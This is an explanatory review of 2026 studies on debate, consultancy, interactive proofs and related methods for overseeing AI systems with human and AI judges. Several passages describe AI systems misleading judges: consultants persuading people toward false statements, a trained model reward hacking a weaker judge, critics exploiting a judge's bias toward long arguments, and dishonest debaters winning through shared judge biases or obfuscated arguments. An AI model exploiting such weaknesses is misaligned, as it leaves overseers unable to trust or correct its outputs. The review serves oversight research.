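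In *consultancy*, the usual comparison, one AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Many experiments assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. This shows how judges respond when a capable AI argues for a false claim, but it makes the AI less reliable than most systems people use.

Debate could help because each side benefits from pointing out what the other leaves out. If one AI quoted only the few web pages that support a false claim, its opponent would have reason to quote the ones that contradict it. Proponents of debate hope that lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly.

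*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results of earlier experiments. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer questions about a long story. In 2023, Julian Michael and others found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judge couldn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found that debates between language models helped both human and AI judges under similar conditions. But Zachary Kenton and others found that year that when AI judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently work better than having the judges answer alone.

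When the story is hidden from judges, debaters can help just by quoting it, so their help doesn't show that judges can evaluate an argument that is hard to follow. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, where raters could already see the search results, two reports arguing for opposite verdicts made no clear difference.

### Debate with human judges

Carro and colleagues analysed the answers of 507 people in five experiments on scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most of the public. For each question, people chose between a true statement and a false one. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research and then lost interest.

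People chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements, and answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. A third group read a debate but then answered a different question on the same general topic.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate, same question (92 people) | Debate, related question (89 people) |
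|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence before | 57.4 | 58.2 | 53.1 |
| Confidence after | 73.4 | 67.9 | 57.1 |

Debate significantly improved accuracy on the same question (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). Going by the percentages, 23 of the 92 people changed their answer after debate, 19 to the true statement and 4 to the false one. After consultancy, 34 of the 80 people switched, 16 to the true statement and 18 to the false one, so the consultant was persuasive whichever side it defended.

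Consultancy also produced the largest rise in confidence, 16 points, although accuracy did not improve. If the ratings are treated as percentages, overconfidence grew from 6 points to 25 after consultancy but fell from 17 to 10 after debate. The ratings weren't collected as probabilities, so the overconfidence figures are only a rough guide.

The comparison between the two methods is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. That group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished 8.8 points apart, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so final accuracy alone doesn't show that debate is better. The pattern of switching is stronger evidence for debate.

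Confidence after a debate did give some indication of accuracy. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% were right. That rose to 75% among the 27.6% of them whose confidence was at least 85. An overseer's low confidence after a debate could therefore be a reason to ask for a second opinion.

Discussing a debate afterwards did not add to this benefit. When people did so in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. People who discussed it with two language models also became more confident, and their accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

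### Debate with AI judges

AI judges gained less from debate. When they could rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of the models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could add little and could lead them to change a correct answer. Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a true or false belief about the topic. Under those instructions, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference to several others.

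Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, and another said whether it agreed. Neither had to defend a position it thought was false. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

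In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked less for themselves after reading its opinion. This explanation rests on only five pairings, so it needs further testing. Human overseers might make the same mistake of accepting a criticism as expert opinion instead of checking it. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, so an overseer may not need to read several rounds of argument.

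### Using debate to train an AI

Debate is meant to supply a reward for training, but most experiments have tested it only on finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model at Google DeepMind. The model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as its reward. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

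In the comparison version, the model earned a reward r equal to the share of eight judgments that accepted its solution. As training continued, r rose, but the solutions became less accurate and the judge got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned a reward of 1 − r. The judge stayed reliable for much longer in this version.

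Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability matters more when nobody knows the answers, because a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop training in time.

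Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's critiques. Without a limit, the critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for valid criticisms that needed more words. In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train the critic to convince the judge, but it learned slowly.

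The study had no human judges, but people also become more confident when explanations are longer, so a critic trained on their verdicts might learn to exploit the same weakness.

### Resolving the disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask two AIs with different answers to settle their disagreement instead of trying to win. In each round, the AIs look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a judge reads the discussion and decides.

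If the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, then approximately

judge's accuracy = P(AIs agree on the right answer) + q × P(AIs still disagree)

Here q is the judge's chance of picking the right side when the AIs disagree. In a standard debate they always disagree, so accuracy is q. Suppose q is 55%, and the AIs agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong one in 20%, and remain divided in 30%. Accuracy is then 50% + (30% × 55%) = 66.5%. If they agree on the right answer in only 30% of cases and on a wrong one in 40%, accuracy falls to 46.5%, below the 55% of a standard debate.

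On difficult expert-level questions, weaker AI judges reached 62.1% with this method and 49.2% with debate. The theory assumes that at least one AI starts with the right answer and that both are reasonably calibrated. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the AIs generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say a fundamentally dishonest AI could defeat either method.

The judge contributes little when the AIs agree, so much of the gain comes from better answers rather than better judging. An overseer who accepted every answer the AIs agreed on would be as confident when both made the same mistake as when both were right.

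### Checks with known odds

An *interactive proof* is a procedure from computer science in which a powerful prover convinces a weaker verifier by answering questions the prover can't prepare for. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt it for a person checking a language model. They note that in Michael's consultancy experiments, many judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In their procedure, the person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, and arguments don't count as evidence. Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says.

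One example is the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), which is slow to calculate by hand. A randomized test due to Rūsiņš Freivalds catches a wrong product at least half the time and takes much less work than repeating the calculation. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five such tests.

People also make mistakes when they run the tests. If someone errs in 2% of tests, a correct product will fail at least one of the five tests about 10% of the time. With 20 tests, that rises to about 33%. Adding tests therefore protects against false claims but makes people more likely to reject true ones by accident. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can keep both risks low, even though one large check would be too demanding.

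Many oversight tasks lack a test as powerful as Freivalds'. In another of the paper's examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule against one randomly chosen requirement. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks only one, each check has a 5% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 59 random checks, with repeats allowed, to find it with 95% probability, so it would be easier to check all 20 requirements once. A few random checks would probably miss the one faulty clause in a contract of several thousand pages.

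The guarantees also depend on knowing how often people make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested the approach only with language models in both roles. The answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate only for some pairs of models. Their procedure doesn't train the AI, but it shows what an overseer's questions must achieve for answers from an AI that may be trying to mislead to count as evidence.

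### Judges who share a bias

If judges tend to make the same mistake, debate training can reward an AI for exploiting it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Konstantinos Voudouris and others showing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. The word limits in the DeepMind experiment addressed one such error after the researchers noticed it, but a bias that nobody has noticed would remain.

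Voudouris and colleagues suggest using a diverse jury. Carro and colleagues took the individual verdicts of people who had read the same debate and sorted them into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict was correct in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. If three people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority will be right 65% of the time.

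Voting lowers accuracy on questions where most judges lean the wrong way. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the panels mixed different models and personas, but did not help panels of seven copies of one model. A jury therefore needs people or models that make different mistakes, and a developer may not know in advance which ones do.

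### Arguments too long to check

Even without exploiting a bias, a dishonest debater might win by making an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the error or can't show it to the judge. Elasky and colleagues call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed *prover-estimator debate*, a form of debate meant to reduce this risk.

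The other methods are meant to make the judge's task smaller. Cooperating AIs can isolate one disputed step, and an interactive proof replaces a long argument with a series of short checks. But small steps can still be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges found some of the invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

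The debates that helped people in Carro's study contained at most about 600 words and concerned simple factual choices. They don't show whether people could follow a debate about a long proof or a contract of several thousand pages.

### Whether overseers learn from debate

A debate can lead someone to the right verdict without making them a better judge of the next case. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing this by having one group answer a question related to the one debated. That group was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers conclude that the benefit seems to carry over, because accuracy was almost the same as in the group who answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points either way, so true accuracy on the related question could be substantially lower.

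The related question also came immediately after the debate and was on the same topic. Someone who had just learned that supersonic airliners existed could use that fact to answer another question about them. Pruthi's method suggests a stronger test, in which people judge a series of cases with debates and then judge new cases without them, ideally some days later. Researchers would compare them with people who had practised on the same cases without debates.

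Overseers may not need lasting improvement if a debate is available for every case. But they would then depend on the debaters each time, and would be no better prepared to notice an error that both sides missed.
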